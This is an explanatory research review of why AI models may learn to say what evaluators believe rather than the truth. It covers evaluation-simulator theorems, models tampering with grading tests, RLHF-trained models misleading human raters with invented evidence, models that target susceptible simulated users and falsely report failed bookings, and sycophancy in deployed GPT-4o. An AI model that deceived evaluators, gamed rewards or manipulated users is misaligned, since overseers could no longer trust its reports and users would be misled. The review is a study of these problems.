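Friedl and colleagues prove that an agent's honest answers are exactly the truthful ones if the agent has enough information to settle the question and is capable enough. Capable enough means that it earns close to the maximum reward under every change to the environment, for example when a wind gauge jams and the agent has to stop relying on it. Two of Friedl's colleagues, Richens and Everitt, had already shown that an agent that adapts this well must have learned roughly how the world works. If the evidence settles the question,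 the true answer has probability 1 in the real diagram. An agent whose diagram is nearly right will give that answer a probability above one half, so it will be the agent's best guess.

So rewarding true answers is a sensible way to encourage honest ones, at least where someone can tell which answers are true. But the theorem covers only questions with "enough information", which means that the evidence leaves no doubt at all. Even the linesmen who are right 99% of the time don't meet that condition. For less certain questions, the paper gives a simpler argument. If somebody infallible checks the answers afterwards, an agent gets the most reward on average by giving its best guess, whether or not that guess turns out to be right.

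### When the evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern

Real evaluators make mistakes. Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable if, given what the agent sees, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. They prove that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable agent is an evaluation simulator.

Suppose the model assigns a 95% probability to a program containing a memory fault, and the engineer passes 70% of the programs that look like this one. Answering "incorrect" earns an average reward of 0.3 and answering "correct" earns 0.7, so a model that maximises its reward answers "correct", even though it assigns that answer only a 5% probability of being true. Random mistakes don't create this incentive. If the engineer instead mislabels a random 30% of all programs, "incorrect" earns 0.68 on average, so the honest answer earns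 more than the dishonest one.

For a question with two possible answers, the model switches from the honest answer to the dishonest one when the engineer is more likely to be wrong than right. A fault that the engineer misses 40% of the time is below that threshold, so it does no harm as long as the model can't predict when the engineer will miss it. A more capable model may be able to. If the engineer usually misses the fault in files of more than a thousand lines, a model that has learned this can give the honest answer on short files and the dishonest one on long files.

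The theorem assumes that the agent's answer does not influence the verdict, which excludes much of what happens in RLHF. The engineer decides, without hearing from the model, whether the code works. But raters usually read the model's answer first, and a good explanation may persuade them to accept it. The theorem therefore covers models that anticipate an evaluator's opinion, but not models that change it.

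It also describes agents that reach the maximum reward, which real models don't. An experiment suggests that models may learn to cheat without coming close to that maximum. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles that they could either solve or pass by tampering with the test that graded them. The models learned to tamper when as little as 1% of their training examples contained tampering. Those examples showed them exactly how to do it, however, so this is only indirect evidence about what models learn from an engineer's wrong verdicts.

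### The impossibility theorem

The result that gives the paper its title deals with an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training at all. It has three conditions:

1. The evaluator is right in every training situation.
2. There is at least one situation outside training in which the evaluator would be wrong.
3. The training strategy is indifferent between agents that perform perfectly in training.

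Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares two goals an agent could have: giving the true answer and matching the evaluator's verdict. In training, the evaluator is always right, so the same answers achieve both goals. Outside training, some program has a fault too subtle for the engineer to find, and the two goals require different answers about it. An agent that always matches the evaluator performs perfectly in training, and by the third condition, training may produce that agent. The argument would still hold if training included correct labels for a thousand more simple programs.

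"Indifferent" here means that, for all the developers know, the procedure could output either agent, so the conclusion is close to the premise. The proof adds that both agents exist and that even perfect labels are not enough to distinguish them. It doesn't establish how likely the evaluation simulator is, and the theorem holds whether training produces the simulator half the time or once in a billion runs. The theorem doesn't apply to a strategy that is known to favour honest agents, either because of how networks learn or because the developer can inspect more than the agent's behaviour. "Impossibility" is a strong word for what Friedl and colleagues have shown, which is that correct labels alone cannot guarantee an honest agent.

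Any set of training examples fits more than one rule. Photographs of cats taken before 2026 fit both "call it a cat" and "call it a cat until 2026 and a dog afterwards", and adding more photographs from before 2026 can't show which rule a network has learned. Nobody worries about the second rule, because it is contrived and networks don't learn it. The evaluation simulator is harder to dismiss, because "say what the engineer would say" is a natural rule and describes exactly where the labels came from.

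### When people have no word for it

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the people who question it represent the world with the same variables, so every question is about something both sides represent, such as whether a program works. The researchers acknowledge that without this assumption, it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

A model might represent illness in terms of bacteria, while the person questioning it has never heard of them. To the questioner, Alice is simply "sick", and sickness comes and goes for no visible reason. To answer "Will Alice be sick tomorrow?" honestly, the model has to work out what the bacteria will do, translate this into the questioner's idea of being sick, and report the result. An evaluation simulator can skip the translation by predicting what the questioner will see and what they would conclude from it.

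Even if networks prefer simple solutions, as developers might hope, they may not learn to be honest, because translating between the model's concepts and human ones may be complicated. If the two sets of concepts are far apart, describing how a person interprets the evidence could be simpler than describing how every human concept maps onto the model's. A preference for simplicity would then favour the simulator, which would give wrong answers exactly when the evidence misleads people, for instance if Alice has taken something that hides her symptoms.

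Even a perfect translation into the questioner's terms loses information. If the questioner has no concept of bacteria, the model cannot mention them when asked whether anything is wrong with the well. This may do less damage than it seems, because things that people cannot describe mostly matter to them through effects that they can describe. The questioner can ask whether people who drink from the well will fall ill. But this only works if the model has worked out those effects and somebody thinks to ask about them.

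How much a model's concepts differ from people's is an empirical question. Christiano and colleagues thought a simple mismatch, such as a model representing atoms where people think of solid objects, was unlikely. They worried more about messy internal computations with no short explanation in human terms. They also allowed that large language models might mostly use the same concepts as people. These models learn from human writing, so it helps them to represent whatever people write about, but they can also represent other things.

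### Does training pick whatever scores best?

The impossibility theorem treats training as a search through all possible agents that keeps any with a perfect score. A serious objection comes from the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, who argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward works more like a chisel. When a robot gets a reward for picking up rubbish, the update strengthens the computations that led to the pickup, such as those for recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The computations the robot ends up with therefore depend on which ones were active when the rewards arrived.

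In the vault example, this view makes honesty look easier. The predictor already computes where the diamond is before anyone trains the reporter. Connecting that result to the reporter's answer might take only a small change to the network, while simulating a person's reasoning would mean building something new. Training would then reach the honest reporter first and keep it, because correct answers leave no errors to push the network towards anything else. Christiano and colleagues also found this plausible at first sight, and argued only that nothing guarantees it. If the objection is right, training favours the honest reporter and the theorem's third condition fails.

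One experiment supports the premise that the effect of training depends on more than which answers are rewarded. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. They told it to pass the tests even if it had to add a special case for the faulty one, which it did 28% of the time. The researchers kept only honest solutions, checked them by hand, and trained the model on these and the reasoning that preceded them, leaving out the instruction to cheat. The model then cheated more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. In half of the reasoning texts the model mentioned the tests, and in about a third it stated an intention to pass them, even though every final program was honest.

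This result fits the view that training strengthens whatever led to the answer, but here that made the model worse even though every label was correct. However, the model was trained to reproduce the written reasoning along with the program, including the suspicious thoughts. Removing the reasoning from the training data would better test whether rewarding an answer also strengthens the hidden computation behind it. The effect also depended on the starting model. Two newer models that cheated a lot before training cheated less after training on the same data, though still more than they did after training with the instruction left in.

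The reply to Turner's objection is that training does shape mechanisms, but this leaves open which mechanism it will shape. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) argues that several quite different sets of motivations would earn a model the highest reward. Which one emerges depends on what the essay calls an implicit prior, meaning everything besides reward that makes some outcomes likelier than others. This includes a preference for simple or fast computations and the habits a model has from its first round of training. The prior might well favour the behaviour that developers intend, since they describe it to the model and human writing is full of examples, but Turner's chisel metaphor doesn't show that it does. The essay also concedes that its approach won't help much in predicting the outcome if early accidents of training strongly determine it.

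The reply is stronger for language models than for the vault. The vault's predictor learned from video, so it would have to learn to model human opinion from scratch. A language model learned by predicting what people write, so it can already work out what a person would say. Getting it to give that as its answer may take as small a change as getting it to report what it represents as true. The claim that honesty has a head start is therefore much weaker for the systems that developers actually train with RLHF.

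*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a more hopeful account of the prior. It proposes that a language model first learns to simulate many different characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, many correct answers might favour an honest character, who would presumably stay honest when the questions get hard. The idea helps most with questions that some person could answer, because human writing contains plenty of honest people but none who knows things that no human knows. A character who sincerely repeats what well-informed people believe would also fit the labels.

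Developers can try to influence which rule a model learns by telling it about its evaluator. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a model to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and wrongly agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the simulated evaluator was. Each prompt stated how suggestible that was. After training, the researchers told the model that its evaluator was not suggestible at all, which no training prompt had said. Its accuracy averaged 74%, compared with 52% for a model trained on the same rewards without the descriptions. When the descriptions were shuffled so that they no longer matched the rewards, accuracy was 48%.

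In effect, this method deliberately trains an evaluation simulator and then asks it to simulate an evaluator who is never fooled. The idea is clever, but the test was easy. Whenever agreement earned less than 1, telling the truth already earned more, so the model had practice with evaluators who rewarded honesty. The researchers also knew the answer to every sum and how much to trust each evaluator. Still, three of the nine training runs did not remove the model's tendency to agree.

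Only questions where the two reporters disagree could settle the dispute. The experimenters must know the truth, the model must be able to work it out, the evaluator must be predictably wrong, and no such question may appear in training. Experiments on whether models generalise from easy questions to hard ones come close to this design, but many don't distinguish a model that copies the evaluator's mistake from one that makes its own. Tools for reading a model's internal states could help distinguish them.

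Some variations would test the objection itself. If repeating the same training with the examples in a different order sometimes produces an honest reporter and sometimes a simulator, chance events during training matter more than any general tendency toward one or the other. If honest reporters appear reliably with perfect labels but disappear once 1% of the labels contain a predictable mistake, the head start is real but small. Comparing a model trained on human writing with one trained on video or sensor data would show whether practice at predicting people makes the simulator easier to learn.

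Developers could also tell a model that its evaluator holds a particular false belief and will grade accordingly. If the model switches to the false answer, it is following the evaluator. If it sticks to the truth, it may be honest, or it may have recognised the test and be giving the answer the testers want. Repeating the test in less obvious forms would make the second explanation less likely, but every version needs a question whose answer the testers already know.

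## How often do people miss errors, and does training make the errors harder to see?

Researchers can count missed errors only when someone already knows the right answers, so most of the evidence comes from exam questions, mistakes that researchers planted, and tasks with an answer key.

### Skilled people outside their own field

In 2023, Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of biology, physics and chemistry questions meant partly for studying how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Specialists wrote the questions, and other specialists in the same fields got 65% of them right, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Each question had four options, so guessing would have scored 25%.

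GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the questions came out, and current models beat the specialists. The gap between specialists and non-specialists still matters, because it shows how little half an hour of searching helps people without the training. It is probably an extreme case, though. The question writers aimed for questions that a search wouldn't settle, and working out an answer is usually harder than checking one that comes with reasons.

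Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used more ordinary material: news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models. Crowdworkers marked whether each text contained a factual error. Some texts came from a model with a hidden instruction to write cautiously, and others from a model told to be authoritative and persuasive. The researchers then carefully checked a sample of 300 texts themselves. Compared with that check, the crowdworkers underestimated the share of texts with factual errors by 5 percentage points for the cautious texts, 16 points for texts written with no special instruction, and 22 points for the assertive ones.

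The researchers counted fewer factual errors in the cautious texts than in the ordinary ones, perhaps because the cautious texts were shorter and contained fewer claims. But the crowdworkers thought the cautious texts had more errors.

The share of errors that the crowdworkers missed must be at least as large as these gaps, because the gaps are fractions of all the texts and a false alarm on one text cancels a miss on another. But the size of the gaps depends on the researchers' own marking, which they concede isn't strictly unbiased.

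A separate group scored texts for overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the score more than any other fault, and a factual error lowered it much less, so training on these scores could favor guessing over saying "I don't know". Assertive texts also tended to get higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, but this can't show whether the tone raised the scores or good texts seemed more assertive.

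A reader's general impression of a text also seems to affect how they judge its facts. Crowdworkers marked a text as less factual when the researchers paired it with the wrong request, even though the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. Readers can also miss flaws that they are able to understand. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that people noticed some flaws in summaries only after a model had pointed them out.

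### Experts and their answer keys

Specialists do better, but they also make mistakes that other specialists miss. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of 2,500 very hard questions from experts in many fields. Phan, Gatti and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with the official answer on 15.4% of the public questions, and on about 18% in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert is enough to count as disagreement.

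FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, estimated that about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam are wrong or misleading. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading*, the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

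A larger audit from the Chinese company Alibaba, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used outside specialists, AI models and in-house experts to check the whole collection. It kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and labelled 689 as uncertain. Some revisions only repaired the explanation or the notation, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers.

One clear mistake was in the answer to a question about speculative decoding, a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. The question was how often the second model accepts the draft if the two models are identical. The answer key gave a rate below 1, because different hardware routines round numbers slightly differently. In theory the rate is exactly 1, and the question writer had confused the method with the hardware it runs on.

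On items where the auditors changed the question or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, so many of its apparent errors there were due to mistakes in the exam. Some of this rise comes from how the auditors looked for faulty items, since one sign they used was disagreement between AI models and the answer key.

Expert mathematicians also missed errors in FrontierMath, a set of problems they wrote and vetted. Epoch AI, which maintains the set, reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) listed 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the set.

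These rates probably exaggerate how often experts err in ordinary work. Builders of such exams want questions that leading models fail, and a question with a wrong answer key looks hard because models that answer it correctly are marked wrong.

### What expert graders catch

*EduPanel* (2026) measured detection more directly by planting errors in some of an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. Experts then rated how far they agreed with each assessment. If a rating of 2 or lower counts as a rejection, they caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct assessments.

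With the payoffs from the earlier bluffing example, a model facing these graders would gain by stating any claim more than about 26% likely to be true.

The experts also didn't always act on the errors they spotted. They changed 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error, and 17% after seeing a correct assessment. A developer who collected only the final ratings would have learned little from the experts' doubts.

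Experts also choose what to check. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026) describes how ten researchers tested a system that answers questions about scientific papers. All ten compared its answers with the papers, but only one set out to check the citations. The others came across wrong citations by accident. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense because a citation looks like evidence that somebody has already checked the claim.

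When a study has no planted errors, agreement between graders gives a rough idea of their reliability. Two experts who graded AI answers in graph theory for *GTBench* (2026) had agreement scores of 0.57 and 0.52, which *GTBench* classes as moderate. Agreement between an AI judge and the same experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, so the experts agreed with the AI judge about as well as with each other. Even a high score would be little help in detecting an error that everybody finds convincing.

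AI assistance may help people find errors. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), qualified judges graded AI-written proofs, and partway through the project the researchers began showing them an AI-written summary of each proof with possible issues. The judges reported that this made them faster and better at finding errors. Agreement between judges did not change significantly, which the researchers took as a sign that the summaries had introduced no bias, but this also doesn't confirm that accuracy improved.

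### Raters who don't rate

All these studies assume that the graders try. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a September article for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reported that several contractors had lost their jobs for using AI while helping to train OpenAI's models. One shared an apparent termination letter questioning the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, a company that supplies such contractors, said it forbids the practice and immediately removes anyone it catches. Another contractor, who had worked on models for various companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

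The article relies on a few anonymous contractors and some internal documents, so it doesn't show how common any of this is. Honest raters can outvote a few people who choose at random or sabotage the work, but contractors who consult the same chatbot would all repeat its mistakes.

Developers also use AI judges openly. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether such judges notice what users notice. They had a model revise faulty replies twice, once with a user's complaint and once without. Some complaints came from real conversations. For the rest, they had a model add errors to good replies and write the complaints. One error removed the condition from a database command, so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones.

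The complaints helped the models revise their replies. In the real conversations, the larger of the two models resolved the user's issue in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. The researchers then took the cases where only the revision made with the complaint had resolved the issue, and asked a strong AI judge which revision was better. In the real conversations, the judge picked the one made with the complaint in 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's. With the planted faults, the figures were 55% and 81%.

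The judge could declare a tie, so the 34% figure is not necessarily worse than chance. The results from real conversations are also uncertain because an AI model decided whether each revision had resolved the issue. In a sample of real conversations, its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check (0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 for the planted faults.

The results for planted faults are therefore more reliable. When the larger model acted as the judge, it picked the right revision 88% of the time on questions where it could repair the fault without help, and 72% of the time on questions where it had needed the complaint. An AI judge is thus weaker on the errors that it would make itself, whereas a user who has run the command and lost the accounts can tell that something went wrong without understanding databases.

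### Training against evaluators who can be fooled

People can miss errors even if training hasn't made them harder to see, so Wen and colleagues had people judge answers a model gave before and after RLHF. Besides their programming task, they used a reading task in which each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) and two possible answers. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it.

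The reading task used two reward models: a task-specific one that imitated people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and a general one that learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' replies. In programming, the reward for passing two simple tests had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different evaluators' verdicts.

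For the reading task, the researchers then recruited 35 evaluators through the freelancing site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students. These evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts and were not told whether an answer came from before or after training. The researchers drew 250 questions for each task.

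| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' wrong verdicts | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings while correctness barely improved. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its rise can't come from the model failing on different questions. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

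Error rates rose for most evaluators, so a few gullible people don't explain the results. The share was 71% in the task-specific reading setting, 76% in the general one and 90% in programming, although with ten programmers the statistical evidence there is borderline (p = 0.049). Evaluators also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort doesn't explain the results either.

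Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more convincing, including invented statistics that evaluators cited as their reason for agreeing. The trained model's wrong programs had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied on running tests instead of reading the code. The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's could pass all three to five tests.

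As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate and, when wrong, misled people far less often. So the flawed reward seems to have caused the harm, but the control doesn't show whether a competent developer's reward would have the same flaws.

### A reward model that never saw the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on the experiment and found serious problems in its code. In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the story. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was correct.

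The model in training often lacked the information it needed, too. The code cut each story to a few hundred tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough to determine the answer. In the researchers' reruns of the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the starting model from the published code chose B in 88.5% of cases. A model that can't find the answer in the text can't learn to get it right, so it can earn more reward only by arguing better.

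Chandna and colleagues then fixed the general reading setting. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and prompted it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%.

An ablation undid some of the repairs to test which change mattered. It kept the new model and the reasoning but brought back the shortened passages and the reward model that had no access to the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement.

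But reward hacking, which they define here as reward rising while accuracy falls, did not return. The missing story therefore can't be the only reason it appeared in the original setup, although their summary attributes it entirely to the missing information. The new model or the reasoning must also have mattered, unless the difference was due to chance, but they didn't test the two separately.

Their definition of reward hacking also excludes some bad outcomes, such as a model becoming more persuasive while its accuracy stays flat, which is close to what Wen and colleagues reported. Only human evaluators could show whether this happened in the ablation, and Chandna and colleagues ran no human study. They reran one of the three settings, and each run took eight high-end processors about three days.

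Chandna and colleagues report that the original team, Wen and colleagues, regards the limited information as part of the design. In their reply, Wen and colleagues argued that people with little time can't check a long text either, and that common training software routinely shortens long inputs. They accepted that leading laboratories might have enough computing power to avoid this problem but expected many other companies to face it. They also said that whether a failure is "unintended" is a matter of degree.

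The reply describes a real problem, but it doesn't justify the paper's claim to have tested standard practice. The paper didn't mention that the code had shortened the passages or that the reward model was never given the story. The human evaluators did have the passage, though only for three minutes.

### What survives the dispute

The human measurements still stand, since the reanalysis neither repeated nor contradicted them. People accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, even though they were trying to be right. In the reading task, this shows what can happen when the reward depends on an argument and not on the evidence. Developers could create the same conditions by accident whenever raters can't see or understand the evidence for a claim.

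The results are much weaker evidence about RLHF in general. The false positive rate rose 24 points in a setup where the model usually couldn't find the answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it. When both could read the story, training made the model more accurate. A developer whose raters have the evidence and whose model can work out the truth shouldn't expect a similar rise.

The programming result has held up better, though nobody has rerun it. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The central flaw in the reward was also realistic, since students in the pilot study did check programs with a few simple tests.

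A better experiment would give a current model everything it needs to answer correctly and vary only what the reward model and the evaluators can see. If evaluators' false positive rate rose only when the reward model lacked the evidence, developers would know to give it that evidence. If the rate also rose when the reward model had everything, the original paper's warning would apply much more widely.

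### When users give the feedback

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can teach a model to mislead people. They write that this has already happened in deployed products, but they attribute it to feedback from users, which they distinguish from the judgements of paid annotators.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues analysed comparisons that crowdworkers had made for Anthropic. They found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. The crowdworkers had held the conversations themselves, so they were both the users and the raters.

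In a separate test by Sharma and colleagues, people usually preferred a helpful correction to a well-written reply that endorsed a misconception, but did so less reliably when the misconception was harder to check. Wen and colleagues point out that Sharma and colleagues had explicitly told a model to deceive people. The test therefore shows that people can fall for such replies, but not whether ordinary training would produce them.

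In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models to earn approval from simulated users. Some of the models learned to manipulate or lie, for example by claiming that a booking had gone through when it had failed. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and target them while treating everyone else normally. Carroll later co-wrote the reanalysis of Wen and colleagues' experiment.

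A developer who checked average conversations would probably see nothing wrong. Filtering the training data with an AI judge helped in some cases, but in others it produced subtler manipulation. The study shows that a model can learn to exploit a small group without anyone intending it, but the users were simulated, so it doesn't measure how many real people would reward such behaviour.

In a real-world case from April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, together with other changes, had weakened the reward that kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly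 off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

This is the strongest evidence that approval can mislead a developer outside the laboratory. However, OpenAI had changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much the user ratings contributed. It is weaker evidence that people miss errors, because a user who recognizes that praise for a poor business plan is undeserved may still give it a thumbs-up.

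Clicks and paid ratings measure different things. Paid raters have to judge every answer in the batch, but users click only when they feel like it, so their feedback comes disproportionately from people who are delighted or annoyed. Raters follow instructions, and Cox reports that some of OpenAI's contractors specifically check whether replies are too sycophantic. Users have no such guidelines, and they are often asking about their own essay, symptoms or marriage, which makes a pleasant answer more tempting. They also usually see only one reply, so they can't spot what is missing by comparing it with a better one.

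A model can also learn more about a user than about a rater who reads a finished conversation. Over a long exchange, the user reveals what they believe and what they hope to hear, and their reactions show which answers please them.

In other ways users are the better judges. They know what they meant by the question, and they may find out whether the advice worked, as the complaints in the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues show. A click made right after reading can't reflect whether the advice worked, though feedback collected once the outcome is known could. When a user gives a thumbs-up to a program the AI wrote, the developer usually can't tell whether the program ran or only looked good.

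The two kinds of feedback sometimes overlap. People who vote on Chatbot Arena compare two answers, as paid raters do, but they choose their own questions and follow no detailed instructions. The general reward model in the reading experiment was trained on their votes. After Chandna and colleagues repaired that setting, accuracy rose to 72%, which suggests that ordinary users' preferences can help train a model to answer correctly if the reward model can read the evidence.

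## Can a model be trained to say what it does not know?

Even raters who catch every error can teach a model to make things up, because they don't know whether the model had any way of knowing the true answer.

### When the rater and the model know different things

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a talk at the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2023 that training a model to imitate good answers can teach it to make things up. This imitation comes early in the training that follows pretraining. The Decoder, reporting on the talk, gives the example of a training question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the answer "Solo". The example teaches a model that already has this fact to report what it knows, but it teaches a model that lacks the fact to produce a plausible title anyway. The answer is correct in both cases, and the person who wrote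 it can't tell which of the two the model is learning.

| | The training answer states the fact | The training answer is "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the fact | It learns to report what it knows | It learns to withhold |
| The model lacks the fact | It learns to guess | It learns to admit ignorance |

Leo Gao had already described the same mismatch in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021). A model is particularly at risk of withholding what it knows when developers train it on another model's answers. Goldberg (2023) points out in a post about Schulman's talk that the student may learn to decline questions it could have answered, because it copies a teacher that didn't know the answers.

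Schulman proposed using examples to teach the model phrases like "I don't know", and reinforcement learning to teach it when to use them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and those it makes up are usually wrong and lose reward. This works only if the rater notices the errors, but Schulman acknowledged that raters often lack the information to verify a claim.

If a model never writes "I don't know", the algorithm also has no such response to reinforce. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) shows how this can cancel out a penalty for attempting an answer. Its training method compares each response's reward with the average reward for the same question. If every response attempts an answer, a larger penalty lowers all the rewards equally and leaves the comparison unchanged.

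### Training a model on facts it lacks

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested Schulman's conjecture in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and short factual questions. They asked the model each question 170 times, varying the examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. Then they trained copies of the model on equally large sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts.

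When half the facts were unknown, the model got 43.0% of new test questions right if training stopped at the best moment, and 38.8% if it continued until the model had learned every example. Training on unknown facts alone did more damage. Accuracy on questions the original model had reliably answered was then 95.6% if training stopped early and 55.8% if it ran in full. The harm also spread to other kinds of question, so learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. The model learned unknown facts slowly, so stopping early avoided most of the harm.

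The researchers also tried replacing the answers to the unknown half with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of 100 questions, that is about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong before. Most people would accept seven fewer right answers in exchange for 35 fewer wrong ones. *Alignment for Honesty* (2024), by Yang and colleagues, scores the benefit and the drawback separately. "Prudence" is how often a model declines questions it can't answer, and "over-conservativeness" is how often it declines questions it could answer before training.

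The researchers tested only one model, now old, and used wrong answers as a stand-in for hallucination. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that a follow-up study found that a model facing an unfamiliar question imitates the responses that came with unfamiliar questions in its training. If so, relabelling the unfamiliar training questions is a sensible fix. But Gekhman and colleagues could find the unknown facts only because they had the right answers to compare with.

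### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the tests developers use to compare models also encourage guessing. Some errors are hard to avoid after the first round of training, because no pattern in the data helps a model work out an obscure birthday. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the researchers expect a model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions. But nine of the ten popular tests they examined marked each answer as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right would score better on average.

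They propose putting the scoring rule in the question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70% it expects −0.2 and should decline.

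*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a follow-up in *Nature* by the same researchers, tested a simple way to reduce errors. A model answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice and declined if its answers disagreed. With GPT-5, wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of all questions, but right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the method. But if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the method raises GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28.

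Telling models the scoring rule helped less than one might hope. Under scoring equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero without the double check, worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

### Rewarding a model for stating its confidence

A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A model that gets 40% of questions right would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every answer 40% confidence, but that wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. Researchers therefore also measure *discrimination*, the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, which is 0.5 when confidence is assigned at random.

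A *proper scoring rule* is a way of scoring stated probabilities under which the best strategy is to state the true one. The best-known is the Brier score, which penalises the squared distance between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the penalties are:

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
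|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

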